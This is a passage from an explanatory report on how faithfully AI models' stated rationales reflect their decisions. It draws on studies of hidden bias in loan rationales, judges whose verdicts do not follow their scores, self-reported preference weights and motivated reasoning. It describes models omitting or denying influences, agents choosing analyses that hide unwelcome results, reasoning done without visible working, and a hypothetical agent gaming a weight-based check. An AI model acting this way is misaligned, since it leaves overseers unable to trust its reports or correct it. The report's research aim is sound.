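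A rationale can omit a factor that affected the decision and also give a reason that doesn't explain it. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 received two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its rationale for rejecting one was that the applicant's debts were too high relative to income, while its rationale for approving the other was that the applicant's good credit outweighed the debts. Both applications listed the same debts and income, so the debt ratio can't explain the different decisions. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but its rationales mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

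The net effect of 3.7 points means that, for most applicants, changing the sentence about religion would not have changed the decision. In those cases, a rationale that doesn't mention religion may well be fine, but a reviewer who sees only the rationale can't tell which cases they are.

A rationale can also mention a factor without being honest about it. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up race and sex far more than the other models. It cited one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, against 6% for GPT-4.1. But in loan cases it often wrote that such details were irrelevant. The researchers' method counts that as a mention and drops the feature, even if it affected the decision. A rationale that names a factor and wrongly denies that it mattered is arguably worse than one that leaves it out, because the denial reassures the reader.

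The method can also test only features that the suggesting model thinks of. A rewritten case may change more than intended, and the researchers threw out 42% of candidate features for that reason. When they secretly instructed a model to favour certain features, the method found 85% of them. It can't determine whether an unmentioned factor is a bad one, since formal writing, for example, might be useful information for a lender. The hospital could use the method to list possible unmentioned influences to investigate.

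### Verdicts on several criteria

Hiring experiments change one fact and record a yes-or-no decision. An agent that weighs cost, security and speed can score each option on each criterion before it chooses, which gives a reviewer more evidence. The reviewer can then check whether the scores explain the choices.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, asked this about model judges, which are language models that grade the answers of other models. On a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests, each judge compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The researchers used regression to find the weights that best predicted the verdicts from the five scores. They then calculated how much of the variation in the verdicts was left over:

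R² = 1 − (squared errors of the predicted verdicts) / (squared distances of the verdicts from their average)

If the five scores predict every verdict exactly, R² is 1 and nothing is left over. If they are no better than guessing the average each time, R² is 0. The unexplained share is 1 − R²:

| Judge | Share of verdicts' variation that its own scores leave unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
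| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning first | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, no reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning first | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, no reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

So the judges often reached verdicts that didn't follow from their own scores. This could be because the criteria depend on each other, as when fast recovery is worthless without security. But a second regression that allowed for interactions and curves explained only 2 to 4 points more.

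*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) attributes the whole unexplained share to factors outside the stated criteria. That seems too strong, since some of it could be randomness. The instructions also asked the judges to consider how much each criterion should count for the type of question. A judge could follow them by giving correctness more weight for a programming question and style more weight for a poem, and a single set of weights for all 500 requests would then fit its verdicts badly. The figures show that a reader couldn't reconstruct the verdicts from the scores, but they don't show why.

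A good fit wouldn't show that the criteria decided the verdicts either. Each judge wrote its five scores and its verdict in one response, so it could have favoured an answer from the start and scored the criteria to match. This may be why most pairs of criteria had a correlation above 0.93, with answers that did well on style nearly always doing well on safety too. Regression can't identify which criteria decided the verdicts when the scores are so closely correlated.

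These are old models, and newer ones may follow their criteria better, but they are still influenced by things no criterion mentions. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers attached to a grading scale's levels and kept the descriptions the same. After the grades were converted back, they differed from the judges' earlier grades by more than normal run-to-run variation would explain. No judge was fully immune, and a larger Qwen3.5 model was more sensitive than a smaller one on four of the five benchmarks. A judge's rationale is unlikely to mention that the numbering affected its grade.

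The hospital could run Feuer and colleagues' check on its own agent without access to the model's internals. It would need the agent's scores and choices for a few hundred purchases, including some where the cheap supplier isn't also the fast one.

### Predicting the next choice

An incomplete rationale can still be useful. A manager who reads that the agent chose the supplier Alder for its price may correctly guess that it will choose the cheaper supplier next time, even if the rationale omitted other factors in the choice.

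Mayne and colleagues built their measure of faithfulness on this idea. In one of their tasks, a model reads a patient's profile, predicts whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, sees the profile and the answer, and guesses what the first model would answer for a similar patient who differs in one or two details. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

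(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, it has gained 9 of a possible 30 points, so the score is 30%. A score of 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative score means it made the predictions less accurate.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics. Explanations helped for every model, with scores from 11.0% to 36.5%. Using the models' reasoning instead led to the same conclusion. The explanations are better evidence about rationales than most research offers, because the models wrote them for a reader. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar two-stage test with both human and model readers, and Mayne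 and colleagues count its results as positive too.

The scores can't reach 100%, because a model that sometimes changes its answer at random isn't fully predictable. For Qwen3-32B, the highest possible score was about 78%, and its explanations scored 36%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

A plausible explanation might help a predictor no matter which model wrote it. To check, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points. For the Claude models, the scores were 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with the other model's. Mayne and colleagues stress this advantage as a sign that models have some private knowledge of how they decide, but its small size is just as striking. Most of an explanation's value came from what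 another capable model could have worked out from the case and the answer. Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain themselves in roughly this way, by working out plausible reasons from the situation and what they did. Training may improve models' explanations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to report which parts of an input had affected an answer.

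Between 5% and 15% of explanations were badly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car carry on and explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved and killed the men again, so the principle it stated had not determined its choice.

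Explanations were least useful in dilemmas like this one, with an average score of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for predicting diabetes. This counts against using rationales to check tradeoffs, because dilemmas require weighing the worth of one thing against another, such as $11,000 against a newer audit, rather than judging what the facts suggest, as in predicting diabetes.

These results are consistent with the hiring studies, because a predictor that doesn't account for a religious bias of 3.7 points will still guess nearly every loan decision correctly. An explanation can therefore score well on prediction while omitting what a regulator would want to know. Rationales can give an operator some help in predicting what the agent will usually do, but ruling out a particular influence requires testing for it.

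### Reasoning that the task requires

Written reasoning deserves more trust when a model can't solve the problem without writing out the steps, because the steps then have to contain at least some of what produced the answer. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, makes this case. It suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad that a model uses for planning and memory, and not as a story about its thinking. On this view, the scratchpad is useful if it holds enough for a reader to catch a problem, even if it leaves some things out.

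Karvonen and Marks suggest that the same distinction may explain their own results. A model can screen a résumé without writing out any reasoning, so the reasoning it does write can give acceptable-sounding reasons that didn't drive its choice. The written reasoning might be more accurate on a problem the model can't solve without it.

Choosing between two suppliers is more like judging the résumé than solving the hard problem, though parts of it do require written work. To compare five years of storage bills with different discounts and price rises, the agent probably has to write down intermediate figures, and those are likely to be the figures it used. Once it has the totals, it can decide that a recent audit isn't worth the money without writing anything. The text is therefore likely to be more reliable about the arithmetic, which the hospital could check anyway, than about how much weight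 the agent gave each consideration.

A hard problem doesn't guarantee sound reasoning either. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examined school mathematics problems, where researchers can check each step. Models often reached the right answer through invalid steps, and did so more often on harder problems. In 2025, Arcuschin and colleagues found that some models working on hard mathematics jumped to a correct answer by an illogical step and presented it as rigorous, though the same model called the step illogical when asked about it separately. Such steps may still have helped to produce the answer, but a reader can't treat them as a sound argument for it.

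Many people already infer more from a model's chain of thought than it can support. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *CoT Is Not Explainability*, estimated that almost a quarter of recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 medical papers.

Models also need written reasoning for fewer tasks than before. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that several properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute's tests included mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, and GPT-6 Astra solved them with no written working. The figure for earlier models was about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought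 monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found in November that models with better basic training can do more reasoning without writing it down. In time the hospital's agent may be able to work out even the five-year storage bill without writing out the calculation. Any figures it did write would then be as much an account for the reader as its reasons are.

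## Whether models can report their own weights

The hospital could instead ask its agent for the numerical weights it gave to cost, security and recovery speed. Weights are easier to check than reasons, because the hospital can estimate them from the agent's choices and compare the estimates with the agent's answer. Plunkett and colleagues made this comparison with the models they had trained on the choices of 100 invented characters. Their test is the most direct so far of whether a model can describe how it makes a tradeoff.

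### Asking for the numbers

Each character had five random weights between −100 and +100, one for each attribute of the options. A negative weight meant that the character wanted less of that attribute. Macbeth was as likely to dislike high ceilings in a condo as to like them, so a model couldn't guess his weights from common sense.

After GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had learned these preferences, the researchers showed them new pairs of options and asked them to report only how heavily they were weighting each attribute, not their decision. They did this ten times per character, each time in a fresh conversation, and averaged the answers. The models never saw their own choices, so they couldn't infer the weights from them.

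The weights the models reported correlated with the weights they actually used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the training on characters, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. So the trained models could quantify, with moderate accuracy, preferences that nobody had described to them.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The best result that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

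The third experiment tested preferences that nobody had trained into the models. The models chose for 100 new characters, for example between two cereals for Jean Valjean, based on their own ideas of what each would want. The correlations were 0.46 and 0.40 before any training on reports, and 0.71 and 0.70 after training on correct reports about the original characters, so the improvement carried over to new characters and new kinds of choice.

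This last result is closer to the hospital's situation but is weaker evidence of introspection. A model that associates Jean Valjean with poverty may choose the cheap cereal and also report a high weight on price, and a different model could predict both the choice and the report. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the first experiment with openly available models. All but the smallest reported their weights more accurately than chance before any training, and the researchers suspect that common sense shaped both the choices and the reports.

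### What a correlation leaves open

A correlation summarizes hundreds of weights, but a reviewer usually wants to know about one decision. Suppose an agent's true weights are spread evenly between −100 and +100, as the characters' were. A reviewer who guessed zero every time would typically be off by about 58 points. A reviewer who made the best use of reports that have a correlation of r with the true weights would typically be off by 58 × √(1 − r²) points.

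The reviewer may care more about which of two criteria counted for more. If the weights and the reports both roughly follow a bell curve, the chance that the reports put two criteria in the right order is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π:

| Correlation between reported and used weights | Typical error in one weight | Chance of ranking two criteria correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 points | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50 points | 67% |
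| 0.75 | 38 points | 77% |
| 1 | 0 points | 100% |

Even at 0.75, if a reviewer's best estimate of the security weight is 40, the true weight could plausibly be close to 0 or close to 80. When the agent reports that security counted for more than cost, it has the order wrong nearly one time in four. This error is more common when the two weights are close, which is when a reviewer most needs the answer.

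These figures may slightly understate how accurately the models report their weights, because the researchers could only estimate the weights the models used, and errors in the estimates lower the correlation. But a correlation also misses some mistakes. Suppose the agent's weights are 80 for cost and 40 for security, and it reports every weight 20 points too high. The correlation would be perfect, yet the hospital would conclude from the reported weights, 100 and 60, that the agent would give up 0.6 points of cost for a point of security, when it would really give up only 0.5.

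Plunkett and colleagues averaged ten reports for each character. The hospital's agent writes only one rationale for each order, which is likely to be noisier than an average of ten.

### Good choosers that report badly

Atkinson and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Models of every size learned to choose well, and the weights they used had a correlation of about 0.9 with the intended ones. But only the largest model showed signs of learning to report its new preferences. The models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters reported theirs less accurately than chance, and tended to name attributes they gave low or negative weight as ones they favoured. The researchers have no firm explanation for this.

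The largest model learned to choose according to the intended weights long before it could accurately report the weights behind its choices. Partway through a longer training run, its choices matched the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports matched its choices at only 0.25. Later, these figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model on reports. Someone watching only its purchases would have seen a modest improvement in its choices and missed the much larger improvement in its reports.

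Some training runs of Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model produced both good choices and accurate reports. In the other runs with good choices, the correlation for reports was 0.3 or lower. The hospital therefore has to test the version of the agent that is doing the buying, because it can't rely on results for GPT-4o or for an earlier version of its own agent.

Atkinson and colleagues also compared the models' internals. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the learned preferences took effect five or six layers earlier in the model that reported its weights accurately than in the one that didn't. The preferences may have to take effect early enough for the layers that turn knowledge into words to use them. In support of this, a 14-billion-parameter model that couldn't report its weights became much better at it when the researchers trained only its early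 layers.

They then compared the trained components that mattered for choosing with those that mattered for reporting. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern, the similarity averaged 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in those that didn't. The two groups overlapped, so a reviewer can't yet use this measure to decide whether to believe a particular model. An operator also needs access to the model's internals to use it.

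### Accurate for the wrong reason

Comparing components matters because a report can be accurate without depending on what it describes. In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025) use "causal bypassing" for cases where training changes a model's internal state and separately teaches it to report that change. For example, training an agent to buy cheaply might separately teach it to write that cost matters most. That statement would be true, but it might stay the same after an update changed how the agent buys.

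Plunkett and colleagues accept that their models may have done this. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) say that study had strong controls, but note that the models may have been drawing on stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing the decision as they made it. They also re-examined other experiments that seemed to show models reading their own internal states. In some of these, simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the models.

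An agent's stored knowledge helps a reviewer predict what the agent usually does, but it can't reveal an exception. If the agent usually cares most about price but this time picked Alder because it came first in the list, an agent relying on stored knowledge would still report that price decided the choice.

Training on correct reports doesn't necessarily help with this. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning on self-reports led to causal bypassing. They then tried altering the values the model had to report and training it to report the altered ones, so that it couldn't succeed by learning a fixed answer. This made its reports more accurate, particularly on unfamiliar kinds of data.

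### Would the answer have been different?

An agent might find it easier to report whether one piece of information changed its answer than to give a numerical weight for every criterion. In their work on training models to explain their own computations, Li and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether removing the hint would change its answer, and to what. Its predictions were exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% before training. A Llama model of similar size, trained in the same way to predict Qwen's answers, was right 58.1% of the time.

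A model can have a large advantage in explaining itself, at least after training, but this may come from similarity between the explaining model and the one it explains. In another task, describing what activates particular features inside a Llama model, a slightly older Llama did as well as the model itself. The trained model is also a copy that explains the original, so a hospital using this method would have one model making purchases and another explaining them.

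Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, wanted a model's answer itself to disclose what influenced it. They asked trivia questions with a user's suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure", and told the model to end with a line naming any information its answer relied on. They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer the first time but at most once in the four reruns, and in that case the line should name the suggestion. The line should read "none" if the model gave the suggested answer in at least three reruns or had not followed the suggestion the first time.

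The main score, balanced accuracy, averages how often a model credits suggestions that changed its answer and how often it leaves out those that didn't. A model that always writes "none" scores 0.50. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. The best, GPT-5.5, credited 55% of the suggestions that changed its answer and left out 77% of the others. Nine of the eleven credited no more than 31% of the suggestions that changed their answers. GPT-5 mini credited 71%, but it also credited 65% of those that made no difference.

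Zhou and colleagues' training method, CREDIT, keeps the reasoning and answer from a model's own responses, replaces the last line with the one that the reruns support, and trains the model on the result. This raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.86. Before training, the model credited none of the suggestions that mattered. Afterwards, it missed 14% of them and wrongly credited 14% of the others. When the researchers shuffled the corrected lines among the training examples, the score was only 0.50, so the gain came from more than learning the format.

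The 0.86 comes from only 105 questions. On the larger set that the frontier models answered, the same model improved from 0.53 to 0.79, which is still better than any of them. A crude rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it also does well, scoring between 0.76 and 0.89, because models rarely give the suggested wrong answer on their own. Cases where the answer agrees with the suggestion are more telling, since the reader can't see whether the suggestion caused the agreement. In those cases, CREDIT raised the score from 0.49 to 0.77.

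Suppose a manager tells the hospital's agent that Alder looks fine. A line like this could disclose whether the agent would have picked Alder anyway, which is worth knowing if the manager wanted a second opinion. It would not disclose how much cost counted against security. The trained models also did badly with some kinds of information that matter to agents:

| Where the information came from | Qwen3-8B before training | After CREDIT |
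|---|---|---|
| A tool's output | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Another AI's answer | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Metadata attached to the question | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| A note in the system prompt | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The system prompt holds the operator's standing instructions, so an agent trained this way might still fail to disclose that an instruction had determined its choice. When two pieces of information pointed to different answers, as with offers from rival suppliers, Qwen3-8B scored 0.75. Training on too narrow a set of examples made a model worse at crediting tools. Its score fell from 0.72 to 0.53 after training only on users' suggestions, because it had learned to name either a suggestion or nothing.

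### From numbers to sentences

A model that can answer a narrow question about its decision may still leave the answer out of a written rationale. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted a word, or a phrase such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", into questions. They trained two small models to answer yes or no when asked whether the insertion had changed their decision. For inserted words, the correlation between the models' answers and the truth rose from −0.01 and 0.11 to 0.54 and 0.55. But when the same models explained their decisions in prose, they often didn't mention the word or wrote that it had no effect.

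Cheah and colleagues improved the written explanations by training them directly, rewarding the models for mentioning an insertion if and only if it had changed the decision. The correlation between an insertion's influence and whether the model mentioned it then reached 0.54 for one model and 0.40 for the other. Training on inserted words made one model only slightly better at reporting the influence of users' opinions and didn't help the other. The explanations also became shorter, especially when the model detected no influence, which leaves less room for irrelevant details but also gives reviewers less to check.

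Zhou and colleagues found a similar gap between two parts of the same response. They trained a model to acknowledge the user's suggestion in its reasoning. Its balanced accuracy reached 0.74 there but stayed at 0.50 in the final line, which is all the user would read. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model with accurate reasoning will also make an accurate statement in its rationale.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, hid one word of a text at a time to find which mattered most to a model's classification, then trained the model to name that word. The model also got better at a style of explanation it had not been trained on, in which it edited the text to reverse its own classification. Gains on new classification tasks were smaller and appeared reliably only when the model explained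 itself by naming words.

Doi and colleagues counted an explanation as faithful if hiding the named word changed the classification. For the smaller of their two models, which classified the sentiment of short messages, the share of faithful explanations rose from 12% to 30%. Even the words that the researchers had picked for training passed only 34% of the time, because the sentiment of a message often doesn't depend on any one word. Purchases can also depend on several factors. If Alder wins on price, speed and contract terms together, an agent that must name one decisive reason will fail the test, however accurately it can report its preferences.

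### What changes when the agent is at work

In the weight-reporting experiments, the researchers built the characters' preferences from five attributes and asked the models about all five, none of which a model had any reason to conceal. The hospital doesn't know every factor its agent uses. It could add "position in the list of offers" to the form, but these experiments didn't test whether a model would admit to a factor it isn't supposed to use. The hiring experiments suggest that it might not, since the models there never mentioned race or sex, although nobody asked them to report weights.

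The characters' weights came from training and Jean Valjean's from the models' general knowledge, but a purchasing agent takes many of its priorities from the operator's instructions. If the hospital tells the agent to weight cost at 50 and security at 30, the agent can copy those numbers into its report whether or not it followed them. Similarly, the managers reported the weights they had just learned in a lesson but judged as before. To find out whether the agent follows its instructions, the hospital would have to change them and see whether the purchases change along with the reports.

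The decisions in these experiments were also short, with models seeing two options with five figures each and answering with a single letter. An agent buying storage might look at twenty suppliers, drop most of them after seeing their prices, and compare security only for the last two. Its weights could differ between those stages, and a single set of numbers for the whole purchase would hide that. Written reasoning may help with longer tasks. When Atkinson and colleagues let their largest model reason before answering, its reports stayed fairly accurate even at the point in training when its reports without reasoning were poor, though the researchers tried this on only one training run.

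Accuracy in one format often doesn't carry over to another, so the hospital should test the agent in the format it will use. A separate field for the weights would make testing easier, because the hospital can't compare "security was an important consideration" with an estimated weight.

To test the agent's report of its usual weights, the hospital has to estimate those weights from several hundred choices, and it then no longer needs the report. The reports would be more useful for a kind of purchase that the agent has rarely made. If they proved accurate for storage and office supplies, the hospital might give them some trust for its first ambulance contract. The experiment with new characters offers some support for this, but Li and colleagues advise checking self-descriptions against more rigorous methods whenever the stakes are high.

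Perhaps the largest gap is that the models' reports had no consequences, except that the researchers favoured accurate ones in training. In real use, the hospital might block any order with a reported security weight below 30, and the developer might later train the agent on the orders that passed. The agent can then learn to report 35 and keep buying as before. None of these experiments tested whether models would still report accurately under that pressure. Zhou and colleagues warn that the labels they use to teach disclosure could also teach a model to conceal what influenced it.

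The hospital could reduce the pressure by judging the reports on their accuracy and the purchases on their merits, so that an agent gains nothing by reporting a weight it doesn't use. Li and colleagues suggest another option, reversing the training so that a model's behaviour changes to match its explanations. An agent trained this way would buy according to the weights it states, even if it had no insight into itself. The hospital would still have to compare those weights with its purchases to know whether the training had worked.

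## How training shapes the reasons a model gives

The hospital could get a misleading rationale even if no order depended on a reported weight. Suppose a developer trained the agent on thousands of purchases and rewarded it whenever it saved money. The hospital then tells it to put security first. The agent reads both offers and, before signing with Alder, writes that Alder's audit, though three years old, covered the systems that matter, and that the $11,000 saved could pay for better security elsewhere.

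This is motivated reasoning, or reasoning steered towards a conclusion favoured from the start, which psychologists have long studied in people. If those two thoughts did lead the agent to choose Alder, its account is still faithful. But it might have dismissed the same arguments if they had favoured Birch.

*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) treats motivated reasoning and unfaithfulness as independent problems. An agent can record motivated reasoning accurately. It can also weigh the options fairly but then give the reviewer a tidier account that omits the deciding factor. That account is unfaithful even though the reasoning was not motivated.

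Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) define motivated reasoning differently. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, a model's reasoning is motivated if a hint changes its answer to a multiple-choice question and the reasoning defends the new answer without mentioning the hint. They found that the hint can start steering a model before it writes any reasoning. Classifiers trained on the internal activity of three small open models at that point predicted which answers the hint would change about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, did after reading all the reasoning.

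The most effective hint was a prefilled answer, which the researchers then asked the model to explain. A hospital does much the same when it asks an agent to justify an order that has already been sent.

### Trained one way, instructed the other

Howe and Carroll trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, on two kinds of tradeoff. In one set of questions, the choice was between a guaranteed middling result and a risky option that might turn out better or worse. In the other, it was between a reward now and a larger one later. Each set had just under 300 questions, and the researchers kept about a fifth of them for testing.

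The researchers trained four versions of the model, one to prefer each option. Each version wrote 16 answers to every question, with its reasoning, and scored 1 for recommending the option the researchers wanted and 0 otherwise. The researchers then used a top-scoring answer as an example to imitate and a bottom-scoring one as an example to avoid, and repeated the process for ten rounds. The score depended only on the recommendation, apart from a small penalty for bad formatting, so the researchers didn't reward any particular kind of reasoning.

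Howe and Carroll then gave each version a list of principles that called for the opposite option. As training went on, the models followed these principles less often, and their justifications for not following them grew more strained. In one case, the model chose an immediate win even though the principles called for the greatest long-term benefit. It misread a principle about helpfulness and played down the one about value, writing "I may not even need it in a year".

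The version trained to play safe justified caution when told to take risks, and the version trained to take risks justified gambling when told to be careful. A general leaning towards caution in Llama can't explain both results.

Howe and Carroll had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite read the principles, the question and the reasoning, then score the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). They told it to look for signs of motivated reasoning, such as logical jumps and vague statements. One of the researchers also scored 50 answers by hand. The two scores matched exactly in 27 cases, differed by at most one point in 46, and were at opposite ends of the scale in one. When the researchers grouped the scores into 1–2 and 3–5, Cohen's kappa was 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

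The agreement is good, but all 50 answers came from one version of the model, and the human rater was not an outsider to the study. Howe and Carroll also ran each experiment only once. Gemini had access to what the principles required, so it may have marked some reasoning as strained partly because it ended in disobedience. It could also be too lenient, as when it accepted the argument about not needing the reward in a year.

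The prompt may have encouraged the effect by asking the model which answer it thought was right before taking it through the principles, so the model chose an answer before it began to justify it. When the researchers simply told the models to follow the principles, the models obeyed more often. In most settings, though, obedience still fell during training and motivated reasoning usually still increased. Such reasoning can lead a small reviewing model to approve a choice it would have rejected if it had seen the choice alone.

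Howe and Carroll doubt that a leading developer would train a model entirely on examples that contradict its later instructions, and they don't know what effect a small share of such examples would have. A purchasing agent's setup could resemble their experiment more than a general chatbot's does, because its vendor might train it to save money for every customer, and each customer would then add its own priorities.

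### The same data under another name

An agent can also favour a conclusion even when nobody set out to train that preference. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four agents identical data under different descriptions. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and could write code and choose their own methods. In the medical task, they analysed 20,000 invented health records to decide whether an exposure causes throat cancer. The description called the exposure alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or X. Yang had already asked the agents to compare these possible causes in pairs, and all four rated alcohol the most likely and vaccination the least likely.

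In these data, the exposure caused cancer. Three of the four agents consistently found this when the exposure was alcohol, but mostly missed it when the exposure was vaccination. The same slant appeared when agents looked for manipulation in election returns described as Venezuelan or American, and when they judged whether an attack by Turkey on Cyprus or by China on Taiwan would succeed. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most consistent over the study's 1,800 runs, and its verdicts shifted noticeably only in the election task.

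Such differences aren't necessarily a fault. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a claim is true after seeing the evidence are

odds before × (chance of this evidence if the claim is true / chance of it if the claim is false).

Suppose the health records are four times as likely if the exposure causes cancer as if it doesn't. An analyst who starts at even odds ends at 4 to 1, or 80%, while one who starts at 1 to 9 ends at 4 to 9, or about 31%. Both have reasoned correctly, but only the first would report that the exposure probably causes cancer. Someone who asked what the records show would need to know each analyst's starting odds.

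However, an agent shouldn't change its statistical method because it dislikes a result, and Yang looked for signs that the agents did this. In the first dataset, the exposure was harmful, and the records included follow-up visits and medication use, both measured after the exposure. Adjusting for them made the harm look smaller than it was. Yang then built another dataset, in which the exposure was harmless and the same adjustment made it look harmful. A settled view of how to analyse vaccines should lead an agent to treat the adjustment the same way in both datasets, so using it only where it gives the expected answer would suggest that the agent is protecting its belief.

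The table gives the share of runs in which an agent based its final answer on the adjustment:

| Agent | Harmful, called alcohol | Harmful, called vaccination | Harmless, called alcohol | Harmless, called vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the vaccination runs, Claude Opus 4.8 used the adjustment 66% of the time when doing so hid a harm, and never when doing so would have shown a harm that didn't exist. The agents also kept working longer after an unwelcome result. After running the correct analysis of the harmful exposure, Claude ran an average of 4.5 more commands if the exposure was vaccination and 1.1 if it was alcohol. Yang calls the evidence for motivated reasoning suggestive, and it was weaker in the other two tasks.

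An agent could write a respectable rationale for any of these runs, since analysts routinely choose what to adjust for. The belief that influenced the choice needn't appear in the record. The hospital's agent might similarly believe that well-known suppliers are secure, and accept an old audit from one of them that it would have questioned from a lesser-known one.

More exact instructions narrowed the gap between the alcohol and vaccination verdicts. With GLM-5.2, it fell from 88 percentage points to 72 when Yang specified which effect to estimate, and to 54 when Yang also pointed out that the two measures came after the exposure. The hospital could likewise set a maximum age for audits, so that the agent would have less to decide and therefore less room to slant its argument.

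### Can a post hoc rationale still be evidence?

In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen and colleagues changed the reasons models give by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a fairly small set of examples. They trained one version of each of three models, with 9 to 12 billion parameters, on rules of thumb about fairness and cheating from a dataset based on Reddit discussions. They trained another version of each on reversed rules that favoured self-interest. They then gave the models 100 dilemmas. In some, an administrator discovers that favouritism decided an appointment, and the model has to choose between silence and disclosure and explain its choice.

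Two of the researchers sorted a sample of the rationales without knowing which version had written them. Of the original Llama model's rationales, 40% cited safety or professional rules and 40% cited moral principles. After training on the reversed rules, 85% cited self-interest, such as protecting a reputation. Qwen changed much less, and about 70% of its rationales still cited moral principles.

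Prompts could have as much effect as training. When the researchers told the Llama versions to value honesty and fairness, all the sampled rationales cited moral principles, even those from the version trained on reversed rules. A prompt urging the opposite made 85% of the original model's rationales self-interested. These Llama percentages are rough because each comes from about 20 responses.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that even post hoc rationales can serve as audit evidence because a forum, in Bovens's sense, judges the explanation it receives, not the actor's private thoughts. They add that the explanation reveals a model's priorities. One agent might conceal a problem to respect confidentiality and another to protect itself, and an auditor who saw only the concealment would miss the difference. They also found that the relative frequencies of self-interested and moral keywords in the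 training data correlated with those in the outputs (0.76 to 0.90), which they take as support for tracing a bad justification back to its source.

The argument works well for comparing versions of an agent. Suppose the hospital's agent used to justify its purchases by citing the safety of patient data, and after an update it writes about keeping the finance office happy. The hospital has good reason to investigate, even if neither explanation was faithful.

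The results with prompts limit the argument. With the honesty prompt in place, an auditor could not have told from the Llama rationales that one version had learned from reversed rules. An auditor who found mostly self-interested rationales could not have told whether the training or the prompt caused them. The hospital would have to record the agent's instructions along with its rationales, and it couldn't treat unchanged rationales as evidence that the agent's priorities hadn't changed.

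A rationale is also harder to trace to its source than it appears from the correlations. GPT-5 mini wrote the reversed rules, and the scenarios in that training data were 2.3 times as long as the others. The retrained models may therefore have picked up some of GPT-5 mini's style along with the norms.

Models trained on reversed rules gave clear and consistent reasons for their bad choices, which Nguyen and colleagues admit are harder to contest than muddled ones. Two language models agreed only weakly on whether the stated rule fit the action, which an auditor would naturally check. Their kappa was 0.25, compared with 0.85 on whether a response followed or broke the norm. The rationales are better evidence of how a model tends to justify itself under known instructions than of why it made any one choice.

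### Rewarding reasons that reviewers like

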